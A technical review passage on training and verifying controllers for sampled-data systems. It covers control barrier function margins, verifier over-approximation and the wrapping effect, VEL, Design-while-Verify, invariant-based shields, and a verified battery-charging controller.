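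**Training on the verifier's set** gives the learner an enclosure of every state visited during the step. Wang and Zhu do this with flowpipes, described in the next section, and Kresse and colleagues' tubes also cover the motion between readings. The enclosure can cover all runs from a whole region of starting states, whereas recorded substeps cover only the simulated runs. But this method needs an explicit model, takes more computation and may overstate the violation. For example, interval arithmetic applied to p(t), with t anywhere between 0 and 0.2, gives positions from 0.86 to 1.10, so the reported overshoot is 0.10, ten times the real one. Dividing the step into ten pieces lowers the upper bound to 1.022. Training to reduce the reported overshoot may still lead the learner to brake harder, but part of that overshoot is the verifier's own error.

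For the cart, combining substeps with a small margin seems to be the best tradeoff. Dividing each control step into ten intervals and adding a margin of 0.0003 covers any violation that the checks could miss when the cart brakes at 6, and leaves almost all of the track usable. A proof for all starting states would still need a verifier.

### Margins proved for sampled-data systems

Control engineers call a continuous system with a periodically updated controller a sampled-data system. Much of the work on safety margins for these systems uses control barrier functions. A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive when the state is safe. In continuous time, the controller may choose only actions that satisfy

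h′ ≥ −α(h),

where h′ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the condition holds at every instant, h never becomes negative.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that satisfying this condition only at the readings isn't enough. They compare several stricter conditions that are sufficient. One measure of how restrictive each one is, which they call the physical margin, is the distance from the boundary at which a controller may already have to stop approaching it.

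Their most effective condition uses a bound η on how strongly h can accelerate downwards. At each reading x_k, the action must satisfy

h′(x_k) ≥ −(γ/δ) h(x_k) + ηδ/2,

where γ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. The proof is short. At a time τ into the step, h is at least h(x_k) + h′(x_k)τ − ητ²/2. Substituting the condition gives

h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/δ) h(x_k) + ητ(δ − τ)/2.

If the step started in a safe state, neither term can be negative, so h stays at or above zero until the next reading. The same argument then applies to the next step.

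The physical margin for this condition is ηδ²/(2γ). With γ = 1 and η = A, it is Aδ²/2, four times the acceleration bound of Aδ²/8. The acceleration bound is smaller because it is based on comparing the peak with the values at both ends of the step. The controller has to choose its action when only the first reading is available, so its margin must cover the largest possible error in a straight-line prediction from that reading.

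Breeden and colleagues calculated the margins for a simple wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle of radius 10. The table compares their method with an older bound and an improved version of that bound, whose margin is proportional to δ.

| Control step (seconds) | Older bound | Improved bound | Second-derivative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
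| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

All three guarantee safety, but the older bound is useless at the longer steps. In simulations with a step of 0.1 seconds, the robot turned away from its target under both the older and the improved bound. It passed through a corridor 0.3 units wide only with the two versions of the second-derivative method, and it stopped with the best of the other methods.

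The second-derivative method also limits how long the step can be. The controller always has a permitted action if the step is short enough and the system can move away from danger quickly enough. With a longer step, there may be no action that satisfies the condition.

This form of the condition doesn't work directly for the cart. If h = 1 − p, then h′ = −v, which depends on the current velocity but not on how hard the controller is about to brake. A different condition, from Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, avoids this by predicting h at the next reading, where the position does depend on the braking:

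h(next) ≥ h(now) − γ(h(now)) + b.

Here γ is an increasing function that never exceeds h for safe states, and b is a buffer. If the current state is safe, the next reading must therefore have h ≥ b. Tan and colleagues prove that the whole step is safe if b is at least the step length times the maximum rate of change of h. In the cart's notation, b is Lδ, twice the speed bound, because they measure only from the end of the step. Without the buffer, the condition guarantees safety only at the readings.

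The guarantee assumes that the controller always has an action that satisfies the condition. A cart at position 0.98 with velocity 0.6 and a maximum deceleration of 6 has no safe action left, so a margin would have to affect the controller's earlier decisions.

Tan and colleagues also test their method on a cart, with a limit of p ≤ 10, a step of 0.1 seconds and an initial speed of 2. Their theorem requires a buffer of at least 0.2 at that speed, but they use 0.01 in the simulation. They report that the cart stayed safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this with such a small buffer.

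Other approaches change the safe set instead. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that if holding the input causes a small enough error, the system stays within a slightly enlarged safe set. Small violations remain possible, but a designer can choose their maximum size and then find how small the error has to be. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the safe set using a backup controller that holds each action for a full step, so the set already accounts for the effect of holding.

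### A continuous-time rule that fails in discrete steps

Holding an action can also cause failures that do appear at the readings. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a safeguard that replaces a learned controller's unsafe actions. The safeguard needs no equations for the robot, only a simulator that returns the next state for a proposed action. It accepts the action if a safety index φ, which is positive when the state is unsafe, is low enough at that next state.

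In the experiment, a simple controller drives a wheeled robot forward at constant speed towards a fixed obstacle. The index compares the combined radius of the robot and obstacle with the distance from the obstacle's centre to the robot's line of travel. It is negative when the robot is on course to miss the obstacle and positive when that line passes too close, even if the robot has not hit anything yet.

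Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 steps of 0.01 seconds with two versions of the safeguard. One predicted the effect of each action over the full 0.01 seconds. The other approximated a continuous-time rule by predicting only 0.00001 seconds ahead, although the robot held each action a thousand times as long.

With the full-step prediction, the index fell steadily until it was below zero. With the short prediction, it jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. Zhao and colleagues explain this with the expansion

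φ(x_{t+1}) = φ(x_t) + φ′(x_t) dt + O(dt²),

where dt is the step length. The continuous-time rule controls φ′ but ignores the terms of order dt² and above. Those terms are negligible over 0.00001 seconds, but not always over 0.01.

The experiment is a single example with a very simple robot. The simulator moves the robot in straight jumps from one reading to the next, so the failure shows up in the recorded states, where a learner could be penalized for it. This means it isn't a between-step violation. The cart's failure also comes from holding an action for too long, but it doesn't appear in the recorded states.

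For longer steps, Zhao and colleagues add a safety margin larger than the most that the gap between robot and obstacle can shrink from one reading to the next. They prove that a robot that is safe at one reading is safe at the next, as long as at most one obstacle is close enough to matter at any time. The proof shows that the robot is safe only at the readings, not during the motion between them.

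### How often trained agents do this

It is unclear how common between-step violations are in practice. A brief search found no study that counts them in trained agents.

The usual definitions of safety in reinforcement learning would not reveal violations between control steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an "instantaneous" constraint as one that the agent must satisfy at every time step, which leaves out the time between steps. In *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) require safety at all times, but the learning algorithm they add observes the state only at multiples of a sampling interval.

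A report of zero violations can therefore miss violations that happen between control steps. Zhao and colleagues also tested their safeguard in eight environments from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and recorded no safety cost. The agents earned about 95% of the reward of other safe learning methods. In some of these tasks, the hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can enter, and the cost at each step depends only on the robot's position at that step. A robot that clipped the edge of a circle between two steps would incur no cost. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the measurements could not have detected it.

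Researchers could fairly easily rerun trained controllers with several readings per control step and count the runs that are safe at every control step but unsafe at one of the extra readings. Based on the acceleration bound, good systems to check first would be those with long control steps and strong acceleration that operate close to their limits. Controllers trained to maximise reward may be particularly prone to these violations, because the best reward often lies near a constraint. Thin obstacles deserve a separate check, because a fast vehicle can cross one completely within a single step without accelerating.

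## The Van der Pol oscillator: training on the verifier's over-approximation

Recording more of each run can expose a violation between steps, but not an approximation error. Wang and Zhu's tool, VEL (verification-based learning), deals with both. After a failed check, it trains the controller on the sets of states that the verifier computes, including states the system never reaches. Their running example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system in nonlinear control.

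### The task and the controller

The oscillator has a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, which follow

x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + u.

The term (1 − x₁²)x₂ strengthens small swings and damps large ones, so the system keeps oscillating without control. The controller has to bring it almost to rest. At the start, x₁ lies between −0.51 and −0.49 and x₂ between 0.49 and 0.51. After 120 control steps of 0.05 seconds, both must lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

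On the way, the system must avoid an obstacle, the rectangle with x₁ between −0.3 and −0.25 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.35. Since x₂ is a velocity, the obstacle restricts the system's speed at those positions. The system has to pass through them to reach the target, either faster than 0.35 or slower than 0.2.

A reinforcement learning algorithm produced the initial controller, which is a short program:

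- if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0, then u = 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35;
- otherwise, u = 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71.

The "otherwise" rule applies at the start and takes the system past the obstacle. The other rule then guides it to the target. Wang and Zhu blend the rules to avoid a jump between them. The action is σ(c) times the first formula plus (1 − σ(c)) times the second, where c is the left side of the condition and σ(c) = 1/(1 + e^(−c)). The verifier checks this blended controller, so a proof doesn't cover a program that switches abruptly.

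The signs of the two x₁ terms are probably misprints. Near the target, the printed formula gives roughly x₂′ = 5.79x₁ − 7.56x₂ + 0.35, and the positive coefficient of x₁ drives the state away from the target. If both x₁ terms are negative, the blended controller steers the state above the obstacle, and it settles at about x₁ = 0.049, just inside the target's edge at 0.05. That would fit what happened next, because even a little slack would push a set this close to the edge across it.

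Wang and Zhu report that the controller reached the target in extensive simulations. But when they ran the verifier, the computed set kept expanding, and they couldn't establish that every run ends in the target.

The controller is a program rather than a neural network because the training loop calls the verifier many times. For a small neural controller on this system, two leading verifiers each took more than 100 seconds per check. The final check of the program took 1.74 seconds.

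### How the computed set grows

Suppose a system rotates every state by 45° at each step, and its starting states fill an axis-aligned square. After one step, the true set is the same square tilted by 45°. A verifier that can store only axis-aligned boxes has to enclose it in one that is √2 times as wide as the original square. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that no real run reaches, and the verifier has to enclose the result in a still larger box. After eight steps, the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

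This is the wrapping effect. Smaller steps make it worse here, because the verifier redraws the box more often. A rotation by an angle θ multiplies the width by cos θ + sin θ, which gives the following results for one full turn:

| Rotation per step | Steps | Final width relative to the true square |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 16 |
| 22.5° | 16 | 72 |
| Approaching 0° | Unlimited | Approaching 535 |

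*On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) illustrates a single 45° rotation and traces the discovery of the effect to Moore in 1965. Moore's classic example is a steady rotation, x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁. Removing the control and the term (1 − x₁²)x₂ reduces the Van der Pol equations to this rotation.

Neher and colleagues distinguish wrapping from the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same variable as unrelated. The one-variable example from the first section, x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x, fails because of dependency. Wrapping adds no error there because the true set is always an interval, which interval arithmetic can represent exactly.

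The computed set can grow enormously even when the real system is well behaved. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2023) studies a simple digital filter in which each value is 1.8 times the previous one, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a small input. The sequence settles near 14 when computed with real numbers. In interval arithmetic, subtracting an interval adds to the total width instead of reducing it, so an initial width of 0.1 grows to 117 by the tenth value and to about 10³³ by the hundredth.

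Better verifiers store more than a box. Flow*, the reachability tool that VEL uses, represents each set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus a small interval that bounds the remaining error. The polynomial records how each coordinate depends on the starting state. For the rotating square, it would record that both coordinates come from the same starting point, and eight rotations would return the original square with no growth except from rounding. For a nonlinear system, the polynomial is only approximate, so the interval has to cover the difference and can still grow from step to step.

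VEL processes each control step in three stages:

1. Take the Taylor model of the states at the start of the step.
2. Evaluate the controller's formula on it to get a Taylor model of the possible actions.
3. Enclose all the motion that can follow from those states and actions during the next 0.05 seconds.

Wang and Zhu call the resulting sequence of sets S₀, S₁, …, S_T a symbolic rollout. It replaces the simulated rollouts used in ordinary training.

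### Why a single trajectory misleads

The oscillator's check fails because the last set extends beyond the target. A verifier could pick a state from the part outside, such as x₁ = 0.06, as an ordinary counterexample. If the failure is spurious, no run from the starting box ends there, so replaying runs gives the learner nothing to correct.

A learner that imposes a penalty based on the verifier's report can make the controller worse. In the one-variable example, the verifier's failure combines the state x = 0 with the action −0.5, which the controller takes only at x = 1. The learner might then treat x = 0 as a failing start, although the controller correctly leaves the state there. If it penalises every run from x = 0, all actions look equally bad and the learner has no basis for choosing between them. If it penalises only the current controller's run, every other action looks better, and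 the learner replaces a correct action with one that moves the state away from zero.

The learner could instead penalise the action −0.5 wherever it occurs. That would make the controller less likely to brake at x = 1, and a smaller action there happens to shrink the interval error. But the counterexample doesn't show how much smaller the action has to be, so the learner has no criterion for stopping.

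The harm from a false label depends on the method. In the safety-critic scheme of Boetius and Leue, a simulation first confirms that the controller still fails from a stored initial state, which filters out spurious counterexamples. Without this check, the critic would learn to rate a safe initial state as unsafe. In the path-tracking loop of Clavière and colleagues, a spurious counterexample would be mostly harmless because the model-predictive controller would label the state with a reasonable input. The network would gain an ordinary demonstration, but this would not fix the failed proof.

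Wang and Zhu's own claim is cautious. They write that counterexample-guided synthesis "may not work well" when the counterexamples are paths of concrete states.

### A loss for sets of states

VEL gives the learner a number that measures how far the computed sets are from satisfying the requirement. For a single state s and a linear condition a·x ≤ b, the loss is the size of the violation:

ℓ(s, a·x ≤ b) = max(a·s − b, 0).

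When two conditions must both hold, the loss is the larger of their losses. When either is enough, it is the smaller. The loss of a set is the largest loss of any state in it, and the loss of the whole symbolic rollout is

L = max( ℓ(S_T, target), ℓ(S₁, safe), …, ℓ(S_T, safe) ).

If the oscillator's last set reaches x₁ = 0.06 and has no larger violation, L is 0.01.

The sets from S₁ onwards cover the motion within each control step as well as the readings, so L also includes violations that occur between readings. L is slightly stricter than the specification because VEL requires the system to be in the target for the whole of the last 0.05 seconds, while the specification requires only the final state to be there.

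To compute the loss quickly, VEL encloses each Taylor model in a box. The box can overstate the violation at each step, but this error can't accumulate because VEL doesn't pass the box on to the next step.

A state is safe if it is left of the rectangular obstacle, right of it, below it or above it. VEL computes the loss of the whole box for each of these four cases and takes the smallest. For example, the box with x₁ from −0.36 to −0.22 and x₂ from 0.30 to 0.44 has a loss of 0.05, because raising it by 0.05 would clear the obstacle. If VEL used the worst single state instead, the loss would be only 0.025, half the obstacle's width, and could not increase however much of the obstacle the box covered. Computing the loss for the whole box therefore gives the learner a more useful gradient.

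Wang and Zhu prove that if L = 0, the closed loop satisfies the specification. This follows from the verifier's soundness. The converse is false. A positive L may come from a real violation, from slack in the approximation, or from both, and the learner tries to reduce the total without distinguishing between them.

For this it needs to know how L changes with the controller's parameters θ, which are the numbers in the program. Flow* doesn't provide derivatives, so VEL estimates them by trying nearby controllers. It draws N random directions ω₁, …, ω_N, moves the parameters a small distance ν each way along every direction, and runs the verifier on both versions:

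∇L ≈ (1/N) Σ ω_k · [ L(θ + νω_k) − L(θ − νω_k) ] / ν.

It then replaces θ with θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. Each direction takes two verifier runs, and checking the current controller takes another, so an update needs 2N + 1 runs. Verifiers with differentiable bounds, such as those in the later quadrotor example, avoid these repeated runs.

VEL's initial controller comes from reinforcement learning, but the later updates reduce only L, which contains no reward. Nothing in these updates preserves properties outside the specification, such as reaching the target quickly or using little energy.

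### The one-variable example again

The one-variable system shows both what this loss can achieve and how it can go wrong. With the adjustable controller u = −kx, the concrete loss, computed on real states, is zero for every gain k between 0 and 1, and so is its slope. The abstract loss, computed on the verifier's sets, is the interval bound's overshoot past the safety limit of −0.2:

L(k) = max(k − 0.2, 0).

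Suppose k = 0.5, and VEL perturbs it by ν = 0.01 in each direction. The two verifier runs return losses of 0.31 and 0.29, so the estimated gradient with ω = 1 is (0.31 − 0.29)/0.01 = 2. The true slope is 1, because the formula divides by ν instead of 2ν, but the learning rate can compensate for the factor of two. With η = 0.05, three such updates lower k from 0.5 to 0.2, and the proof succeeds.

Getting the proof means using a slower controller. At k = 0.5, the state falls from 1 to 1/4 in two steps, while at k = 0.2 it takes seven steps to get below 1/4.

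A longer horizon costs more. After n steps, the interval's lower end is

−[ (1 + k)ⁿ − (1 − k)ⁿ ] / 2,

so the largest gain that the verifier will certify for ten steps is about 0.02. The certified loop then leaves about 82% of the starting state after ten steps, compared with 80% after one. Giving the controller ten times as long to act achieves nothing, because the gain has to shrink almost in proportion.

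Adding a target makes the training fail altogether. Suppose x must be at most 1/4 after two steps. The original controller, with k = 0.5, meets this exactly. But the upper end of the interval bound after two steps is 1 + k², so the loss for missing the target is

1 + k² − 0.25 = 0.75 + k².

For gains up to 0.5, this is larger than the safety loss, so it determines L. It is smallest at k = 0, where the controller does nothing. Gradient descent from k = 0.5 would steadily weaken a correct controller, and the loss would never fall below 0.75.

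A graded measure of a spurious failure is therefore useful only if the given verifier can prove some controller correct and the slope of the loss leads towards that controller. Interval arithmetic meets neither condition here. A Taylor model would meet both, because it represents x − kx exactly as (1 − k)x.

### Results on 14 systems

Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 control problems, and it produced a verified controller for all of them. Seven of the initial controllers passed the first check, which took between 0.25 and 233 seconds. The other seven passed only after training on the abstract loss:

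| System | Final check (seconds) | Checking and training (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| B1, a two-variable test system | 27.3 | 86.6 |
| B5, a three-variable test system | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.7 | 25.7 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.6 | 196.0 |
| Quadrotor | 2.2 | 16.5 |
| Unicycle car | 0.8 | 16.5 |
| Cart attached to a spring | 0.9 | 150.9 |

For the oscillator and the spring cart, the guarantee has no time limit. The verifier shows that any run starting in the target region stays safe throughout an episode and ends it back in that region, so the same argument applies to every later episode. For the oscillator, a further check covers runs from the starting box to the target region.

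Wang and Zhu also plot the training loss, averaged over five random seeds, for six of the seven systems, and it falls to zero in all six. This is good evidence that the method can turn a failed proof into a successful one for small programs on systems with few variables.

The evidence about what caused the seven initial failures is weaker. Wang and Zhu attribute them to approximation error because the controllers had performed well in tests, but such tests can miss real failures. Checking the original controllers again with a more precise verifier could help. If a controller passed, it would have been safe all along, and its first failure would have been spurious.

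They also don't report how the controllers' reward changed during this training. The specifications for some systems include a target, which limits how passive a controller can become, but a controller could still meet them while being slowed down as in the one-variable example. It's therefore unclear how much performance, if any, the controllers lost in exchange for the seven proofs.

Wang and Zhu acknowledge that on other problems the loss may settle above zero. In that case the user gets no proof and can't tell from the loss whether the system is unsafe, the program is too simple or the verifier is too coarse.

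### Training neural controllers from scratch

*Design-while-Verify* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from a different group, had already trained controllers on a verifier's sets. It used the same oscillator, starting box, target and obstacle, but with neural controllers and control steps of 0.1 seconds. Its method starts with random parameters, so all of its training comes from the verifier, whereas VEL starts with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

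The experiments used two scores for the reachable set. The geometric score uses the distance between two sets when they are apart and the area of their overlap when they intersect. A controller scores better as its reachable set moves away from the obstacle and overlaps more of the target. The other score treats the last computed set, the target and the obstacle as uniform distributions and compares them using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. As in VEL, the gradient comes from running the verifier on controllers perturbed in opposite directions.

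Overlapping the target is a weaker condition than VEL's. If only part of the computed set lies in the target, some runs may miss the target, and the overlapping part may contain no states the system actually reaches. Wang and colleagues therefore add a final search that divides the starting box into pieces and keeps those whose whole computed set enters the target at some time. On the oscillator, the search kept the entire starting box for a controller trained with the Wasserstein score and 60% of it for one trained with the geometric score.

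They compared their controllers with two reinforcement learning methods, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and stochastic value gradients (SVG), using 500 simulated runs:

| Training method | Updates | Safe runs | Runs reaching the target | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | About 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | Unknown |
| SVG | About 388 | 98.2% | 98.2% | Unsafe |
| Design-while-Verify, four versions | 9 to 12 | 100% | 100% | Proved |

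The update counts aren't comparable in computing time. One update of Design-while-Verify took 72 seconds with the faster verifier and 516 seconds with the slower one, so nine updates took about 11 or 77 minutes.

The DDPG row also shows how easily a real failure can be mistaken for a spurious one. Wang and colleagues attributed the "unknown" result to over-approximation, but about a fifth of the simulated DDPG runs missed the target. Unless the verifier happened to check an unusually good controller, at least part of the failure was real. A set-based loss helps here because the learner can improve the controller without knowing whether the failure is real or spurious.

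Wang and colleagues also tested whether a more precise verifier saves time. With tighter settings, training on the oscillator took about seven updates of 780 seconds each instead of nine of 516 seconds, so total training time rose by about 18%. This is a single comparison, and it doesn't show which setting produced the better-performing controller.

The verifier can also fail to return any usable score. On a three-variable system, one verifier's calculation for the DDPG controller broke down after three steps. A learner can't estimate a gradient from such a result, so starting from a well-trained, easily verified program, as VEL does, may help more than the loss formula suggests.

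Both methods need two verifier runs per perturbation. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of Design-while-Verify, mentions a possible shortcut, which is to train a second neural network to predict the verifier's score from the controller's parameters and have the learner differentiate that network instead. The verifier would still have to provide the final proof, since the predictions could be wrong.

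### When the equations are unknown

VEL and Design-while-Verify both need the system's equations. A 2024 follow-up to VEL learns them from data and uses the abstract loss to keep a reinforcement learner safe while it explores.

The learner fits a model to the recorded transitions and adds an error margin wide enough to cover all of them. It then builds a simplified copy of its neural controller, with a separate linear rule for each control step. It trains this copy to imitate the neural controller while reducing VEL's loss to zero on the learned model. The sets that the verifier computes for the copy define a safe region. The neural controller may take any action that the model predicts will keep the system inside this region. Otherwise, the linear copy takes over.

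In VEL, the controller that runs the system has to become simple or cautious enough to verify, whereas in the follow-up only the backup does. The neural controller can act without restriction as long as it stays in the verified region. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the backup took over in 12% of steps. On a seven-variable model of a molecular network, it took over in 49%, and the learner earned less reward than one trained without safety restrictions, so a small verified region can still limit performance.

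The guarantee is also weaker than VEL's. If the learned model misses the true next state with probability at most p at each step, the system stays safe for t steps with probability at least (1 − p)ᵗ. For p = 0.001 and 200 steps, that is about 82%. The proof also doesn't cover the motion between readings, because the learned model predicts only the state at the next reading.

### The missing comparison

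None of these experiments compares an abstract loss with concrete counterexamples under otherwise equal conditions. Design-while-Verify compares its method with reinforcement learners that receive no feedback from the verifier during training. Wang and Zhu don't compare VEL with any other training method; they ran the neural-network verifiers only to compare how much computation checking takes. A brief search found no later study that makes the controlled comparison.

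VEL's seven initially rejected controllers would be a good starting point. One group of learners could train on the abstract loss and another on individual states from the parts of the computed sets that violate the specification, with the same number of verifier runs for each. A third group could train only on violations confirmed by a simulation with several readings per control step. If Wang and Zhu are right about the cause of the seven failures, the third group would have almost nothing to train on, and the second would make little progress or get worse. Measuring the reward before and after training would also show how much performance each controller lost in order to be verified.

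## The Duffing oscillator and a battery controller: dividing the starting states

A designer can also respond to a failed proof by dividing the starting states into smaller regions and looking for a separate controller for each one. The learner then receives a new set of starting states instead of the failure. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to make neural controllers safe. The verifiers of the time couldn't handle a neural network in closed loop over an unlimited time, so the method left the network unchanged and verified a simple program that imitates it.

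### Imitating the network with a program

The user supplies a program with unknown coefficients, such as θ₁x + θ₂y. The algorithm runs the program in simulation and scores every state it reaches. In a safe state, the score is lower the further the program's action is from the network's. An unsafe state gets a large fixed penalty. The algorithm improves the coefficients by perturbing them in opposite directions, as VEL does, but compares simulations instead of verifier runs.

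The network makes the search easier. For a pendulum with limited force, Zhu and colleagues could not train a safe linear program directly, even after much tuning, but they quickly found one by imitating a trained network.

The verifier then looks for an inductive invariant, which is a set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the closed loop can never leave. It describes the set as E(s) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial that satisfies three conditions:

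- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- E(s⁺) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s⁺ in one control step.

Since E starts at or below zero and never increases, the system stays safe for all time. The user limits the degree of E, usually to 4, and a solver searches for its coefficients.

If the solver finds none, the program may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no invariant of that degree. The solver returns no failing run in either case. Zhu and colleagues therefore define a counterexample as a starting state that no proof covers yet, and their loop works as follows:

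1. Pick a starting state outside all the invariants found so far.
2. Draw a box around it, at first large enough to contain the whole starting region.
3. Synthesise a program for the starting states in the box and try to verify it.
4. If verification fails, halve the box and repeat step 3. If it succeeds, store the program with its invariant and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the invariants cover every starting state. The combined controller checks which invariant contains the current state and runs the matching program.

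### Two rounds on the Duffing oscillator

The Duffing oscillator behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its position x and velocity y follow

x′ = y and y′ = −0.6y − x − x³ + u.

At the start, x lies between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. Both must stay between −5 and 5. The loop needed two programs:

| Round | Uncovered starting state (x, y) | Verified program | Corners of the starting region inside the invariant |
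|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.46, −0.36) | u = 0.39x − 1.41y | Both on the left |
| 2 | (2.249, 2) | u = 0.88x − 2.34y | Both on the right |

The first invariant has the form 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + … + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0. At (2.249, 2) the left side is about 1,130, so the proof doesn't cover that state, which becomes the counterexample for the second round. The second polynomial is about −164 there, so the second invariant covers it. Together the two invariants cover the whole starting region, though neither does alone.

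The counterexample is spurious. Under the first program, the velocity equation becomes y′ = −2.01y − 0.61x − x³, and the energy

V = y²/2 + 0.305x² + x⁴/4

changes at the rate −2.01y², so it never rises. At (2.249, 2), V is about 9.94. From there x can't exceed 2.4 in size, nor y 4.5, and the run stays safe.

The first program is safe from every starting state, so a better proof would have made the second program unnecessary. The value of y can leave the range from −5 to 5 only if its magnitude is still growing at the boundary, which requires |x| to exceed 2.06 and the energy V to exceed 18. V starts at about 13.7 at most and never reaches 18. This calculation uses the continuous equations, but its margin is much larger than the error from the 0.01-second steps in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

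### Overriding the network

At run time, the verified program shields the network, much like the backup controller in VEL's follow-up. It takes over whenever the network's proposed action would put the next state outside every invariant.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with up to 18 variables, using 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. They found verified programs for all 15, in between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. Eleven systems needed only one program, and none needed more than four. Eight of the unshielded networks reached unsafe states in some runs, and the shields prevented all of these violations. The table shows five of the eight:

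| System | Variables | Programs | Unsafe runs without shield | Overrides in 5 million steps | Steps to settle: shielded network / program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 44 / 59 |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681 / 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 146 / 514 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 39 / 55 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 694 / 1,135 |

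The shielded network settled faster than the program on every system, which is the reason for keeping the network. The shield increased the running time by 2% to 21%.

The shield sometimes overrides a safe decision because the proof doesn't cover the next state. On the filtered oscillator, 74% of the overrides prevented an unsafe decision, and the other 24,000 or so were unnecessary. A more flexible invariant can reduce the number of overrides. In a separate test, raising the degree from 4 to 8 cut overrides on the pendulum by about a quarter. But the solver found no degree-8 invariant for the eight-car platoon within two hours.

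The proofs approximate each step by a straight line, s⁺ = s + f(s, u)δ, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge can be inaccurate for highly nonlinear systems. The invariant doesn't cover that error or the motion between readings. VEL, which Zhu later developed with Wang, encloses that motion.

Later work changed how the controllers divide the task. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) switches between linear controllers at fixed intervals during a run. Five controllers and ten intervals give about 9.8 million possible schedules, so the method prunes the search and typically checked fewer than 2,000. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) divides the starting states but repairs a single controller, to fix as many failing regions as possible without breaking those that already pass. *Verified Safe Reinforcement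 Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) again uses several controllers chosen by starting state. In its ablation study, using several controllers increased the share of the starting region that the verifier could prove safe.

### Charging a battery

Coppola and colleagues apply the same idea to charging a lithium-ion cell. Fast charging speeds up the growth of a film on the negative electrode, and the film permanently reduces the cell's capacity. The reward therefore balances charging time against capacity loss. The controller is a neural network that sets the current every 15 seconds from the charge level, voltage, temperature, previous current and elapsed time.

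The cell starts between 2.8 and 4.0 volts and between 17 and 32 °C. It must reach 90% charge within 80 minutes (320 control steps) without exceeding 4.2 volts or 45 °C. The controller must also work for cells that have lost up to 15% of their capacity and whose manufacturing parameters vary by up to 10%.

The electrochemical equations are too complex for the verifiers described so far, so verification uses sampled runs. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the method. Coppola and colleagues simulate charging the battery 100,000 times from random starting conditions and replace each reading with a label. The label records which of 20 bands the battery's charge is in and whether the voltage and temperature are within their limits. A finite model then stores every sequence of six consecutive labels that occurs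 in the runs. One sequence can follow another if its first five labels match the other's last five, as in the earlier example with pairs and triples.

If every path through the finite model meets the specification, the loop ends. Otherwise, the verifier finds the label sequences from which a path can fail and returns the sampled starting conditions that produce those sequences. These counterexamples are real starting conditions, but some may be spurious. A cell that charges successfully can have the same first six labels as a failing path, and the path itself may combine pieces of different runs.

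The first controller failed this check, and its counterexamples were spread fairly evenly over the starting conditions. Coppola and colleagues divided the voltage range into four parts and the temperature range into two, then trained a new controller for each of the eight regions. The starting voltage and temperature determine which controller is used for the whole charge. Together, the eight controllers passed the next check.

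They compared the new controller with standard charging, which applies a constant current and then a constant voltage. The new controller earned a higher reward from every starting condition. In three of the eight regions, it charged up to 20 minutes faster with essentially the same capacity loss. In the other five, faster charging came with more capacity loss. These results all come from simulation, and they leave tests on physical cells for future work.

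### A probability and a confidence

The check guarantees that, for a new starting condition drawn at random, the charge meets the specification with probability at least 99.956%. The confidence in this bound is at least 99.9999%, which means there is at most a one-in-a-million chance of drawing 100,000 samples so unrepresentative that the bound is false.

The bound depends on how many runs it takes to build the finite model. The final model has 166 sequences, and 13 of the 100,000 runs together contain all of them. When so few runs contain every sequence, another run is unlikely to add a new one.

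A failure probability of up to 0.0444% may still matter in use. Over 1,000 independent charges, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 36%, although the true failure rate per charge could be much lower or zero.

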